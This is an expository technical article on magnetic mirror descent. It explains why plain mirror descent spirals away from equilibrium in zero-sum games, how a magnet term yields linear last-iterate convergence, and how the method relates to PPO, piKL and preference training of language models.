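# Magnetic Mirror Descent: From Imperfect-Information Games to Preference Alignment

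## Zero-sum games and why ordinary mirror descent circles the equilibrium

Magnetic mirror descent is a learning algorithm for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) and tested it on small poker variants and on board games with hidden pieces. Wang, Ma and colleagues applied it to training language models in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), using human preferences between two responses as the payoffs.

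In zero-sum games, the average of all the policies that mirror descent passes through approaches an equilibrium, but the current policy circles the equilibrium or drifts away from it. Magnetic mirror descent fixes this problem in the older algorithm by adding to every update a pull toward a chosen policy, called the magnet.

### Policies, equilibrium and exploitability

A policy is a probability distribution over a player's actions or, for a language model, over the possible responses to a prompt. In a one-shot game, the players each make a single choice at the same time. Other games run over many moves and hide information from the players. In poker, for example, a player has to bet without seeing the opponent's cards, and so needs a policy that mixes bluffs and honest bets in proportions the opponent cannot exploit. Sokota and colleagues point out that any game of many moves can be converted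 into a one-shot game whose actions are complete plans of play, although there are usually far too many plans to list. The basic theory therefore uses one-shot games.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has at least one, by von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. If such a game has several equilibria, they all give the same payoffs, and the first player's payoff is called the value of the game.

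Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of equilibrium. It is how much more than the value of the game an opponent can win by playing the best reply to the policy. It is zero exactly when the policy belongs to an equilibrium. Many papers instead report the duality gap, which is the sum of what each of the two players could gain by switching to a best reply. When both players use the same policy in a symmetric game, the duality gap is twice the exploitability.

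A game with three actions in a cycle is enough to show the defect of mirror descent. Action a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, as in rock-paper-scissors. The payoff is the probability of winning, with a tie counting as one half, so the two players' payoffs add up to one instead of zero. Subtracting one half from each payoff makes the game zero-sum and changes nothing else. Against an opponent with policy π, the three actions score

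q(a) = ½π(a) + π(b),  q(b) = ½π(b) + π(c),  q(c) = ½π(c) + π(a).

These scores always add up to 3/2, so the uniform policy, which gives each action probability one third, earns exactly one half against every opponent. It is also the only equilibrium policy. No action can score above one half against an unexploitable policy, so the three scores must all equal one half to add up to 3/2. This happens only when π is uniform.

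Suppose a player starts from the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which gives the probabilities of a, b and c. Against this policy, a, b and c score 0.60, 0.25 and 0.65, so the best reply is c and the exploitability is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15.

### KL divergence and the mirror descent step

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p, π) = Σ p(i) ln( p(i) / π(i) ).

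The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. For the uniform policy u and the starting policy π above, KL(u, π) is 0.241 and KL(π, u) is 0.201. Putting the equilibrium first is the useful order for tracking learning, because the divergence then grows without limit as π's probability for any action with positive probability in the equilibrium approaches zero.

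Mirror descent improves a policy in small moves. At each step the player looks at the current scores qₜ and picks the policy that earns the most against them, minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy πₜ:

πₜ₊₁ = the policy π that maximizes Σ π(i) qₜ(i) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

The step size η sets how far one update may go. A small η makes the penalty heavy and the move short. The maximization has a closed form. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to one, gives ln(π(i)/πₜ(i)) = ηqₜ(i) + constant, and so

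πₜ₊₁(i) = πₜ(i) · exp(ηqₜ(i)) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ is the sum of the numerators. Each action's probability grows or shrinks by a factor that depends on its score. This rule goes by the name of multiplicative weights, and Arora, Hazan and Kale trace the same idea through fields as different as boosting in machine learning and game playing in economics. Mirror descent is the more general family, since other measures of distance can replace KL divergence. With squared Euclidean distance, for instance, the update becomes projected gradient descent for one player and ascent for the other, and Sokota and colleagues note that this version also diverges or cycles, whatever the step size.

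### The outward spiral

In self-play, an algorithm trains against itself. If both players start from the same policy and follow the same update rule, one policy describes them both throughout training.

In the three-action game with starting policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and step size 2, the first update multiplies 0.6 by e^1.2, 0.3 by e^0.5 and 0.1 by e^1.3. The results are 1.992, 0.495 and 0.367, which add up to 2.854. Dividing by that sum gives the new policy (0.698, 0.173, 0.129). Repeating the calculation produces the following run.

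| Step | Policy (a, b, c) | KL(u, π) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.241 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.698, 0.173, 0.129 | 0.289 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.698, 0.094, 0.208 | 0.334 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 0.587, 0.054, 0.359 | 0.393 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.398, 0.040, 0.562 | 0.476 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 0.217, 0.043, 0.740 | 0.560 | 0.261 |
| 6 | 0.102, 0.068, 0.830 | 0.620 | 0.364 |
| 7 | 0.045, 0.135, 0.820 | 0.666 | 0.387 |
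| 8 | 0.022, 0.275, 0.704 | 0.729 | 0.341 |

Each update shifts weight toward the best reply to the current policy. When the policy is heavy in a, weight moves to c. Once it is heavy in c, b becomes the best reply, and b's weight starts to recover from its low of 0.040. The policy spirals away from the equilibrium, with the KL divergence rising at every step. Exploitability rises and falls, so its drop from 0.302 to 0.179 between steps 2 and 4 could be mistaken for progress.

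The rise in KL divergence is not an accident of the starting point or of the large step. Write π′ for the policy after one update from π. Substituting the closed form into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(u, π′) − KL(u, π) = ln Z − η Σ u(i) q(i) = ln Z − η/2,

because the uniform policy earns exactly one half against every policy. Now Z is the average of exp(ηq(i)), weighted by the probabilities π(i). The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average:

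Z ≥ exp( η Σ π(i) q(i) ) = exp(η/2).

The last equality holds because a policy playing against itself wins half the time. The change in KL divergence is therefore never negative. It is zero only if all three actions score the same, which in this game happens only at the uniform policy. In the first step of the run, the change is ln 2.854 − 1 = 0.049, which matches the increase in the table up to rounding.

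Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved the general version for every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions. The result also covers networks of such games and allows players to use different step sizes. Cheung also showed that, for any positive threshold, the spiral eventually keeps at least one action's probability below that threshold at every step. If the divergence stayed bounded, the policies would stay in a region where each step adds at least a fixed amount to it, which is a contradiction. Cheung's theorems assume payoffs between −1 and 1 and step sizes of at most 1/4, but in the three-action game the same reasoning works for any step size because the Jensen inequality above holds for every η.

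Cheung found that in a two-player game whose only equilibrium uses all actions, and with a small enough step, at least two of the probabilities keep falling almost to zero and rising back above a fixed level forever. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that when players learn from sampled actions instead of exact scores, play concentrates near single actions, even though the equilibrium of a game such as rock-paper-scissors is an even mix.

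### The original results on cycling

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017), which gave the phenomenon its name, studies idealized learners that take infinitely small steps. The learners use "follow the regularized leader", a broad family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. Each player chooses the strategy that maximizes its total payoff so far minus a convex penalty. The paper proves that if the game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

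Their proof has two parts. First, the dynamics conserve a quantity, which for multiplicative weights amounts to the KL divergence from the equilibrium, summed over the players. This keeps the trajectory from escaping to the boundary. Second, the dynamics preserve volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences between actions, so a cloud of starting points can never shrink to a single point. By a theorem of Poincaré, a bounded, volume-preserving system returns again and again to where it began.

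In the three-action game, the conserved quantity reduces to the product π(a)π(b)π(c). Starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the product stays at 0.018 and the learner travels around a closed loop. It never reaches the equilibrium, where the product is 1/27, or about 0.037. With steps of finite length, each update moves the learner slightly outside the loop. For small η, this increases the KL divergence by about η²/2 times the variance of the scores under the current policy. Halving η cuts the increase per update to a quarter but doubles the number of updates per lap, so the learner still spirals outward, with about half the drift per lap.

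Bailey and Piliouras proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018) that the KL divergence from an equilibrium using all actions cannot fall. They also proved that the strategies still move toward the boundary when the step size shrinks over time, and under other versions of mirror descent that measure distance differently. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that in games without such an equilibrium, the idealized learner first abandons the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycles among the rest. It converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no mixing.

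The problem also affects methods other than mirror descent. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the method behind several strong poker programs, adjusts play at each decision point according to how much the player regrets not having chosen each action. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) proves that CFR diverges in rock-paper-scissors from some starting points. A current policy can still do well in a particular game without a guarantee. The paper mentions that in heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker, other researchers found that the last strategy of a variant called CFR+ was better than the average one.

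### Why the average converges

An algorithm has average-iterate convergence if the mean of all its past policies approaches an equilibrium, and last-iterate convergence if its current policy does. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) require the strongest form of last-iterate convergence, which gives a guarantee at every step. Without this condition, a learner could cycle until the last step, then output the average of its past policies and still count as having last-iterate convergence.

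Mirror descent has average-iterate convergence, and the identity that proves the spiral also proves this. Replace the uniform policy by an arbitrary policy p:

KL(p, πₜ₊₁) − KL(p, πₜ) = ln Zₜ − η Σ p(i) qₜ(i).

Because scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives ln Zₜ ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Summing over T steps and rearranging shows that the total by which p would have outscored the learner is at most KL(p, π₀)/η + ηT/8. The learner's regret is the largest such total over all fixed policies p.

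The remaining step uses the fact that payoffs are linear. The score of p against the average policy equals the average of its scores against the individual policies. The exploitability of the average policy is thus exactly the regret divided by T, and so

exploitability of the average ≤ D/(ηT) + η/8,

where D is the largest value of KL(p, π₀). For the start (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), D is ln 10, or about 2.303. Over 10,000 steps with η = 0.043, the bound comes to about 0.011. Freund and Schapire, in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), analyzed the algorithm with KL divergence in this way, and obtained both a simple proof of the minimax theorem and a method for solving games approximately.

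The guarantee depends on the step size. With η = 2 the bound never falls below 0.25, which is of little use because exploitability in this game cannot exceed 0.5. In general, the guarantee requires a smaller step as the planned number of steps grows. Cheung remarks that the standard analysis does not settle whether the average converges at all under a fixed step. For a family of games that generalizes rock-paper-scissors, however, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that gradient descent with a sufficiently large constant step keeps regret on the order of √T from almost every starting policy shared by both players, which is enough for the average to converge. Their theorem does not cover multiplicative weights.

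### The cost of storing an average

In a game with three actions, a player can easily track its average policy by storing three running totals and dividing by the number of steps. This is much harder with neural networks, because a network's action probabilities are not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks therefore does not average their policies, and the resulting policy may resemble neither. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) calls averaging neural networks intractable.

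Workarounds exist, but each has a price:

- **Keeping many networks.** *DREAM* (2020), a deep-learning version of CFR, stores the network from every iteration, or from a random subset of iterations, and draws one at random when it is time to play. Computing the average probabilities explicitly means running every stored network, so the cost grows with their number.

- **Training a second network to imitate the average.** Lee and colleagues cite Deep CFR, an earlier system, which does this. The approach adds a training task, and the imitation brings errors of its own.

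For language models, the main objection to averaging is storage, because each policy in the average is a full model. Wang and colleagues describe the resources needed to store past models and run them at inference as prohibitive.

When training starts from scratch, the average also includes the poor early policies. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) identifies this as a disadvantage separate from the computation and memory that averaging requires, because early mistakes continue to influence the result long after the learner has corrected them.

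Several methods make the current policy itself converge. Cai and colleagues give a general way to convert one learner into another whose current policy is the running average of the first learner's policies. This achieves the best known convergence rates for one-shot games, but the player must play the running average throughout, which brings back the problem of representing it.

Another method, optimism, counts the most recent scores twice in each update and subtracts the ones before them. The learner in effect anticipates the opponent's next move. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) proves that if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium uses every action, this method converges to it in KL divergence at a linear rate, meaning that the divergence shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. But the constant depends on the game, and Cai and colleagues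 cite a lower bound under which convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

Regularization instead changes the game by adding a penalty to each player's payoff, strong enough to make the strategies spiral inward. Standard algorithms then converge at a linear rate to the equilibrium of the penalized game, which generally differs from the original equilibrium. Magnetic mirror descent is a regularization method that penalizes each player for distance from the magnet.

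## The update rule of magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent adds one term to the mirror descent step. Sokota and colleagues write ρ for the magnet and define the next policy as

πₜ₊₁ = the policy π that maximizes Σ π(i) qₜ(i) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

The new term, α KL(π, ρ), penalizes distance from the magnet, and the temperature α sets the weight of this penalty. The payoff and the penalty for leaving the current policy are the same as in mirror descent. Both players update at the same time, each using their own scores. In a game with many moves, a player can apply the rule separately at each decision point. An action's score is then the player's expected payoff after taking it, if both players otherwise follow their current policies.

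The penalty for leaving the current policy slows learning but doesn't limit where it can lead over a long run, because the reference point moves as the policy changes. A fixed magnet keeps pulling the policy toward the same point, so it also affects where learning ends up.

A common choice of magnet is the uniform policy u. With n actions, KL(π, u) = ln n − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(i) ln π(i) is the entropy of π, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Penalizing distance from the uniform policy is therefore equivalent to rewarding entropy, which many reinforcement learning methods already do. A magnet can also be a policy worth staying close to, such as one that imitates human players. In language-model work, the magnet is the reference policy, usually the model before preference training.

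When α is zero, the rule is ordinary mirror descent, with its outward spiral. If the magnet is reset to the current policy at every step, the policy still spirals outward, only more slowly, because the two penalties merge into (α + 1/η) KL(π, πₜ), which gives mirror descent with the smaller step size η/(1+ηα). A very large α holds the policy at the magnet almost regardless of the scores.

### The closed form

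The maximization has an exact solution, which follows from the same calculation as for mirror descent. Setting the derivative to zero gives

qₜ(i) − α ln( π(i)/ρ(i) ) − (1/η) ln( π(i)/πₜ(i) ) = constant.

Multiplying by η and collecting the terms in ln π(i) gives

(1+ηα) ln π(i) = ln πₜ(i) + ηα ln ρ(i) + ηqₜ(i) + constant.

The last step is to divide by 1+ηα and exponentiate:

πₜ₊₁(i) ∝ [ πₜ(i) · ρ(i)^(ηα) · exp(ηqₜ(i)) ]^(1/(1+ηα)).

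The symbol ∝ means the results must still be divided by their sum. Sokota and colleagues note that this update takes no more computation than mirror descent.

Splitting the exponent separates the update into two stages:

mₜ(i) ∝ πₜ(i)^(1/(1+ηα)) · ρ(i)^(ηα/(1+ηα)),

πₜ₊₁(i) ∝ mₜ(i) · exp( η̄qₜ(i) ), where η̄ = η/(1+ηα).

The policy mₜ is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the magnet, formed by taking a weighted average of their log probabilities and normalizing. The player takes an ordinary mirror descent step from this mixture, with the reduced step size η̄. Nash-MD, an algorithm for preference training, starts its steps from the same kind of mixture.

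In the three-action game, the starting policy is again (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the step size η is again 2. If the magnet is uniform and α = ½, then ηα = 1, so the mixture gives equal weight to the current policy and the magnet, and the reduced step size is 1.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| Score | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
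| Mixture × exp(score) | 0.861 | 0.429 | 0.370 |
| New policy | 0.519 | 0.259 | 0.223 |
| New policy under plain mirror descent | 0.698 | 0.173 | 0.129 |

Mixing in the magnet lowers the KL divergence from the equilibrium from 0.241 to 0.065, and the mirror descent step then raises it to 0.072. Under plain mirror descent, it ends at 0.289. The mirror descent step still pushes outward, but the magnet's inward pull is much stronger. The example is favorable because the uniform magnet happens to be the equilibrium of this game.

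Over many updates, the rule also changes how much weight past scores carry. Writing γ for 1/(1+ηα) and applying the closed form t times gives

ln πₜ(i) = γᵗ ln π₀(i) + (1−γᵗ) ln ρ(i) + η[ γqₜ₋₁(i) + γ²qₜ₋₂(i) + … + γᵗq₀(i) ] + constant.

In mirror descent, γ is 1, so every past score counts equally and the starting policy keeps its full weight. With a magnet, γ is less than 1, so the weights of past scores and the starting policy shrink with each update. In the example, γ is ½, so after ten updates the starting policy has a weight of only 1/1024 and the magnet has nearly all the weight. Using a policy as the magnet therefore has a very different effect from starting with it.

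If the scores stop changing, the policy converges to π(i) ∝ ρ(i) exp(q(i)/α), which follows from setting πₜ₊₁ = πₜ in the closed form. This limit doesn't depend on the step size, which only affects how the policy gets there. In a game, each player's scores depend on the opponent's policy, and a pair of policies that both satisfy this condition is the regularized equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues prove linear convergence to this equilibrium for small enough steps.

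### Mirror descent on a regularized game

The same update can be derived by changing the game instead of the algorithm. In the regularized game, each player's payoff is the original payoff minus α times the KL divergence from that player's magnet. Differentiating this payoff at the current policy gives the regularized scores

q̃ₜ(i) = qₜ(i) − α ln( πₜ(i)/ρ(i) ),

leaving out a constant that is the same for every action. An action loses score if the player uses it more often than the magnet does, and gains score if the player uses it less often.

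Sokota and colleagues prove, in their Proposition D.7, that magnetic mirror descent with step size η is exactly mirror descent on the regularized game with step size η̄. For KL divergence the proof takes one line. Since 1/(1+ηα) = 1 − αη̄, the closed form becomes

ln πₜ₊₁(i) = (1−αη̄) ln πₜ(i) + αη̄ ln ρ(i) + η̄qₜ(i) + constant = ln πₜ(i) + η̄q̃ₜ(i) + constant.

In the example, the regularized scores of a, b and c are 0.306, 0.303 and 1.252. The original scores of a and c are close, at 0.60 and 0.65, but the penalty makes c's regularized score much higher than a's because c has only a 0.1 share of the current policy. Multiplying the current policy by the exponentials of the regularized scores and rescaling gives (0.519, 0.259, 0.223) again.

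The equivalence holds only for reduced step sizes below 1/α, because 1/η̄ = 1/η + α. Ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game could use a step larger than 1/α, but the factor 1 − αη̄ would then be negative and the update would overshoot the magnet. Magnetic mirror descent cannot overshoot in this way for any choice of η.

The original form of the rule is also easier to analyze. The regularized scores contain a logarithm that grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, but many convergence proofs assume that gradients change at a bounded rate. Sokota and colleagues avoid this problem by approximating only the game's payoffs with a linear function and handling the penalty exactly.

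This idea comes from the proximal gradient method in convex optimization, which minimizes the sum of a smooth function and one that may not be smooth by linearizing the first and leaving the second unchanged. Tseng proposed a version for non-Euclidean distances, and magnetic mirror descent is a special case of it. In online learning, where a player faces a stream of changing payoffs, Tseng's version is called composite mirror descent. According to Sokota and colleagues, a 2010 analysis of it by Duchi and others already implies that the average policy converges, with an error of order (log t)/t. Sokota and colleagues extended the method to games and proved that the current policy converges at a linear rate.

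### Other distances and network parameters

The rule does not depend on KL divergence in particular. Any differentiable, strictly convex function ψ defines a Bregman divergence,

B(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ⟨∇ψ(y), x − y⟩,

which is the height of ψ at x above the tangent to ψ at y. The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. If ψ is the negative entropy Σ x(i) ln x(i), the result for two policies is KL divergence. If ψ is half the squared length of x, it is half the squared Euclidean distance.

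Sokota and colleagues write the general rule as a minimization. Let z contain both players' policies, let z′ contain both magnets, and let F(z) contain the gradients of the two players' losses. Then

zₜ₊₁ = the z that minimizes η[ ⟨F(zₜ), z⟩ + αB(z, z′) ] + B(z, zₜ).

Proposition D.7 holds in this form too, with ∇ψ in place of the logarithm.

With Euclidean distance, the combined effect of rotation and the magnet's pull is easy to calculate. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize (x−1)(y−1) and the other chooses y to maximize it, with x and y unconstrained and both magnets at zero. Without the magnets, each simultaneous gradient step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium (1, 1) by √(1+η²), so the iterates diverge for every step size η. With the magnets, each update multiplies the distance from the regularized equilibrium by √(1+η²)/(1+ηα). For η = α this factor is 1/√(1+α²), which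 is below one, so the iterates converge.

The Euclidean version also applies to the parameters of a neural network. If θₜ is the current list of parameters, L is the loss and ζ is a chosen list of parameters that acts as the magnet, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = [ θₜ + ηαζ − η∇L(θₜ) ] / (1+ηα).

This is a gradient step combined with a pull toward ζ. It is simple to implement, but a small change in parameters can greatly change a network's action probabilities, so keeping the parameters near ζ does not guarantee that the policy stays near the magnet's policy. The linear convergence result also does not generally apply to this version, because a network's loss is not usually convex in its parameters. An intermediate version applies the Euclidean pull to the logits, the numbers that a network turns into probabilities. Sokota and colleagues tried it on a small poker game, where it converged, though possibly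 more slowly than the KL version.

### piKL, MDPO and the KL-penalized form of PPO

The closest earlier method in games is piKL. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that play well but still make moves a person might make. Imitation alone is not enough for this. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that imitation models in chess, Go and Diplomacy play worse than the people they copy. In piKL, each player maximizes payoff minus λ KL(π, τ), where the anchor policy τ imitates human play. This is the payoff of the regularized game, with τ as the magnet and λ as the temperature.

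The difference lies in how piKL uses the past. It has no penalty for leaving the current policy. At step t it computes

πₜ(i) ∝ exp( [ηC(i) + tλη ln τ(i)] / (1+tλη) ),

where C(i) is the total of all earlier scores for action i. Each of those scores has the same weight, η/(1+tλη), which shrinks as t grows. In magnetic mirror descent, recent scores always count most. The guarantees differ as well. Those for piKL concern the average policy, and they allow for opponents' actions that are sampled at random. The linear rate for magnetic mirror descent concerns the current policy and requires exact scores.

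Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, without negotiation. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat unregularized search by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. Two self-play reinforcement learning agents from earlier work predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human moves. Self-play training had produced poor models of human play even when it started from a human-imitation policy, which is consistent with the starting policy's fading weight in the formula above.

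In single-agent reinforcement learning, the nearest relatives are forms of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training neural-network policies. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes a variant, often called KL-PPO, that maximizes the expected advantage of the new policy minus β KL(πₜ, π). The advantage of an action is its score minus the average score under the current policy. The weight β corresponds to 1/η, but KL-PPO adjusts it during training, doubling it when the policy moves much further than a target distance and halving it when the policy moves much less. In the paper's experiments, this penalty worked worse than clipping, which later became standard. Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond a set range.

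KL-PPO reverses the order of the KL term in mirror descent, putting the current policy first instead of the new one. MDPO, which Tomar, Shani and colleagues introduced in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020), restores the mirror descent order. Sokota and colleagues point out that adding an entropy bonus to MDPO gives magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet.

| Method | Pull toward a chosen policy | Penalty for leaving the current policy |
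|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | none | KL(π, πₜ) |
| Magnetic mirror descent | KL(π, ρ) | KL(π, πₜ) |
| piKL | KL(π, τ) | none |
| KL-PPO | optional entropy bonus | KL(πₜ, π) |
| MDPO | optional entropy bonus | KL(π, πₜ) |

These methods usually cannot set a neural network directly to the closed-form solution, so they approach it by gradient steps. The objective that magnetic mirror descent maximizes equals −(α + 1/η) KL(π, π*) plus a constant, where π* is the closed-form solution. Maximizing it therefore means finding the policy nearest to π* in KL divergence that the network can represent. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the corresponding identity for a single KL penalty in language-model training.

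Tomar and colleagues explain that one gradient step per update is not enough. The penalty for leaving the current policy is smallest at that policy, so its gradient there is zero and it has no effect on the first step. In their tests on simulated robots, ten steps per update worked better than one. The pull toward the magnet can affect the first step, because its gradient is generally nonzero whenever the policy differs from the magnet.

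### The direction of the KL term

Researchers call KL(π, ρ) the reverse KL and KL(ρ, π) the forward KL, where π is the new policy and ρ is the magnet. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a policy for using actions that the magnet almost never takes, while forward KL penalizes it for neglecting actions that the magnet often takes.

The closed form depends on this choice. With both penalties reversed in order, the solution is

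π(i) = [ αρ(i) + πₜ(i)/η ] / ( c − qₜ(i) ),

where the constant c has to make the probabilities add up to one and generally has to be found numerically. The geometric mixture has become an ordinary weighted average, and the exponential has disappeared. In the worked example, this version gives about (0.504, 0.248, 0.247) instead of (0.519, 0.259, 0.223).

When steps are small, the direction of the KL divergence should matter little for the penalty on leaving the current policy, because the two directions differ only in terms of third order and higher in the size of the change. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) compared both versions of KL-PPO on simulated robots, and Sokota and colleagues report that the two performed similarly. The small-step argument does not apply to the pull toward the magnet, because the magnet can be far from the current policy.

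The evidence on whether the pull should use reverse or forward KL is mixed. Jacob and colleagues chose reverse KL because it was easier to analyze and implement, and did not find the exact form critical. The tree search they used for chess and Go implicitly uses forward KL. In language-model training, the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats reverse KL to the reference policy as the usual penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL when training a small model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the policy more random than was useful.

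*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports the opposite result, that forward KL did significantly better, but it used a different kind of reference. Its reference was a rough modification of the current policy, meant to protect unlikely but useful tokens. The paper attributes the result to reverse KL forcing the model to copy a reference that was never an ideal target. Reverse KL is thus riskier when the magnet is a poor policy, but it is the direction that produces the closed form and the exact match with mirror descent on the regularized game.

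## A fixed magnet: fast convergence to a shifted equilibrium

Magnetic mirror descent converges linearly to the regularized equilibrium, but this point usually differs from a Nash equilibrium. Lowering the temperature eventually brings the two points closer, although it also requires smaller steps and slows learning.

### The convergence theorem

The main result of Sokota and colleagues, their Theorem 3.4, concerns the general form of the rule, in which z contains both players' policies, F(z) contains the gradients of their losses, and B is the Bregman divergence generated by a function ψ. Write ẑ for the regularized equilibrium and g for the penalty before multiplication by α. The theorem has six conditions:

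- The game is monotone, meaning that ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and z′.
- F is L-smooth, meaning that a change in the policies changes the gradients by at most L times as much.
- ψ is strongly convex, so that B(z, z′) ≥ ½‖z − z′‖², and every update stays in the interior of its domain.
- The penalty g is differentiable and at least as strongly curved as ψ: ⟨∇g(z) − ∇g(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ ⟨∇ψ(z) − ∇ψ(z′), z − z′⟩.
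- ẑ lies in the interior of the domain of ψ.
- The temperature is positive and the step size satisfies η ≤ α/L².

Every step then brings the policies closer to ẑ by at least a constant factor:

B(ẑ, zₜ₊₁) ≤ B(ẑ, zₜ) / (1+ηα).

In a one-shot zero-sum game with KL divergence, most of these conditions hold automatically. The monotonicity inequality holds with equality because the two players' terms cancel. The magnet's penalty differs from ψ only by a linear function, so it has the same curvature. The regularized equilibrium has the form π(i) ∝ ρ(i) exp(q(i)/α), so it lies in the interior whenever the magnet gives every action positive probability. The constant L is the largest absolute payoff, so only the step size is left to choose.

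Subtracting a constant from every payoff leaves the updates unchanged but can lower L. In the three-action game, the payoffs become −½, 0 and ½, so L is ½ and the condition becomes η ≤ 4α. The earlier example with η = 2 and α = ½ therefore used the largest step the theorem allows.

The same limit appears in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies preference games with a fixed reference policy, where the payoffs are also probabilities of winning. Its Lemma B.16 allows mirror descent on the regularized game a step of up to 4α/(1+4α²), which is the reduced step η̄ for η = 4α. The guaranteed factor, 1 − αη̄, is again 1/(1+ηα).

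Theorem 3.4 bounds the distance from ẑ, not the loss in payoff. Sokota and colleagues also prove that the duality gap of the regularized game eventually shrinks at a linear rate. The factor per step is the square root of the one above, so halving the gap can take twice as many steps as halving the divergence.

### Where the contraction comes from

The proof starts from the fact that zₜ₊₁ solves a minimization problem. Its optimality condition gives

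B(ẑ, zₜ₊₁) ≤ B(ẑ, zₜ) − B(zₜ₊₁, zₜ) + η⟨F(zₜ) + α∇g(zₜ₊₁), ẑ − zₜ₊₁⟩.

The last term combines the game's gradients at the old policies with the penalty's gradient at the new ones. Replacing F(zₜ) by F(zₜ₊₁) puts both at the same point and leaves an error,

E = η⟨F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₊₁), ẑ − zₜ₊₁⟩.

After this replacement, the term satisfies

η⟨F(zₜ₊₁) + α∇g(zₜ₊₁), ẑ − zₜ₊₁⟩ ≤ −ηα[ B(zₜ₊₁, ẑ) + B(ẑ, zₜ₊₁) ].

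This bound uses three of the assumptions. At ẑ, neither player can gain in the regularized game by moving toward zₜ₊₁. Monotonicity ensures that the original payoffs add no positive term. The negative terms on the right-hand side come from the curvature of the penalty.

The error E arises because each player responds to the opponent's old policy while the opponent is also moving. Smoothness and the inequality ab ≤ ½a² + ½b² give

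E ≤ ½‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖² + ½η²L²‖ẑ − zₜ₊₁‖² ≤ B(zₜ₊₁, zₜ) + η²L² B(zₜ₊₁, ẑ).

The term B(zₜ₊₁, zₜ) cancels the same term in the first inequality. Adding everything up gives

(1+ηα) B(ẑ, zₜ₊₁) ≤ B(ẑ, zₜ) + (η²L² − ηα) B(zₜ₊₁, ẑ).

If η ≤ α/L², the last term is zero or negative, and dropping it proves the theorem.

The magnet therefore contributes two negative terms. One shrinks the distance to ẑ, and the other offsets the error from simultaneous updates. In plain mirror descent α is zero, so both terms disappear and the inequality allows the divergence to grow by η²L² B(zₜ₊₁, ẑ) at each step. Smaller steps reduce this growth, but no term pulls the policies toward ẑ.

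The rate cannot be improved in general. In the earlier unconstrained example with payoff (x−1)(y−1), L is 1 and each update multiplies the squared distance from the regularized equilibrium by (1+η²)/(1+ηα)². This factor is smallest at η = α, where it equals the theorem's 1/(1+α²). For α below 1, the iterates diverge if η exceeds 2α/(1−α²). When α is small, this limit is about 2α, twice the theorem's limit, so the step size in this example must still shrink in proportion to the temperature.

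In four matrix games taken from single turns of a two-player version of Diplomacy, however, Sokota and colleagues found that the rule converged faster with steps longer than the theorem allows.

### The price of a low temperature

With the largest allowed step, η = α/L², the guaranteed factor is 1/(1+(α/L)²), so the guaranteed speed depends only on the temperature relative to the size of the payoffs. For L = 1 and α = 0.1, each step reduces the divergence by about 1%, so halving it takes ln 2/ln 1.01, or about 70 steps. For α = 0.01, it takes about 6,900. Lowering the temperature tenfold makes learning about a hundred times slower, because the magnet's pull is a tenth as strong and the steps are a tenth as long.

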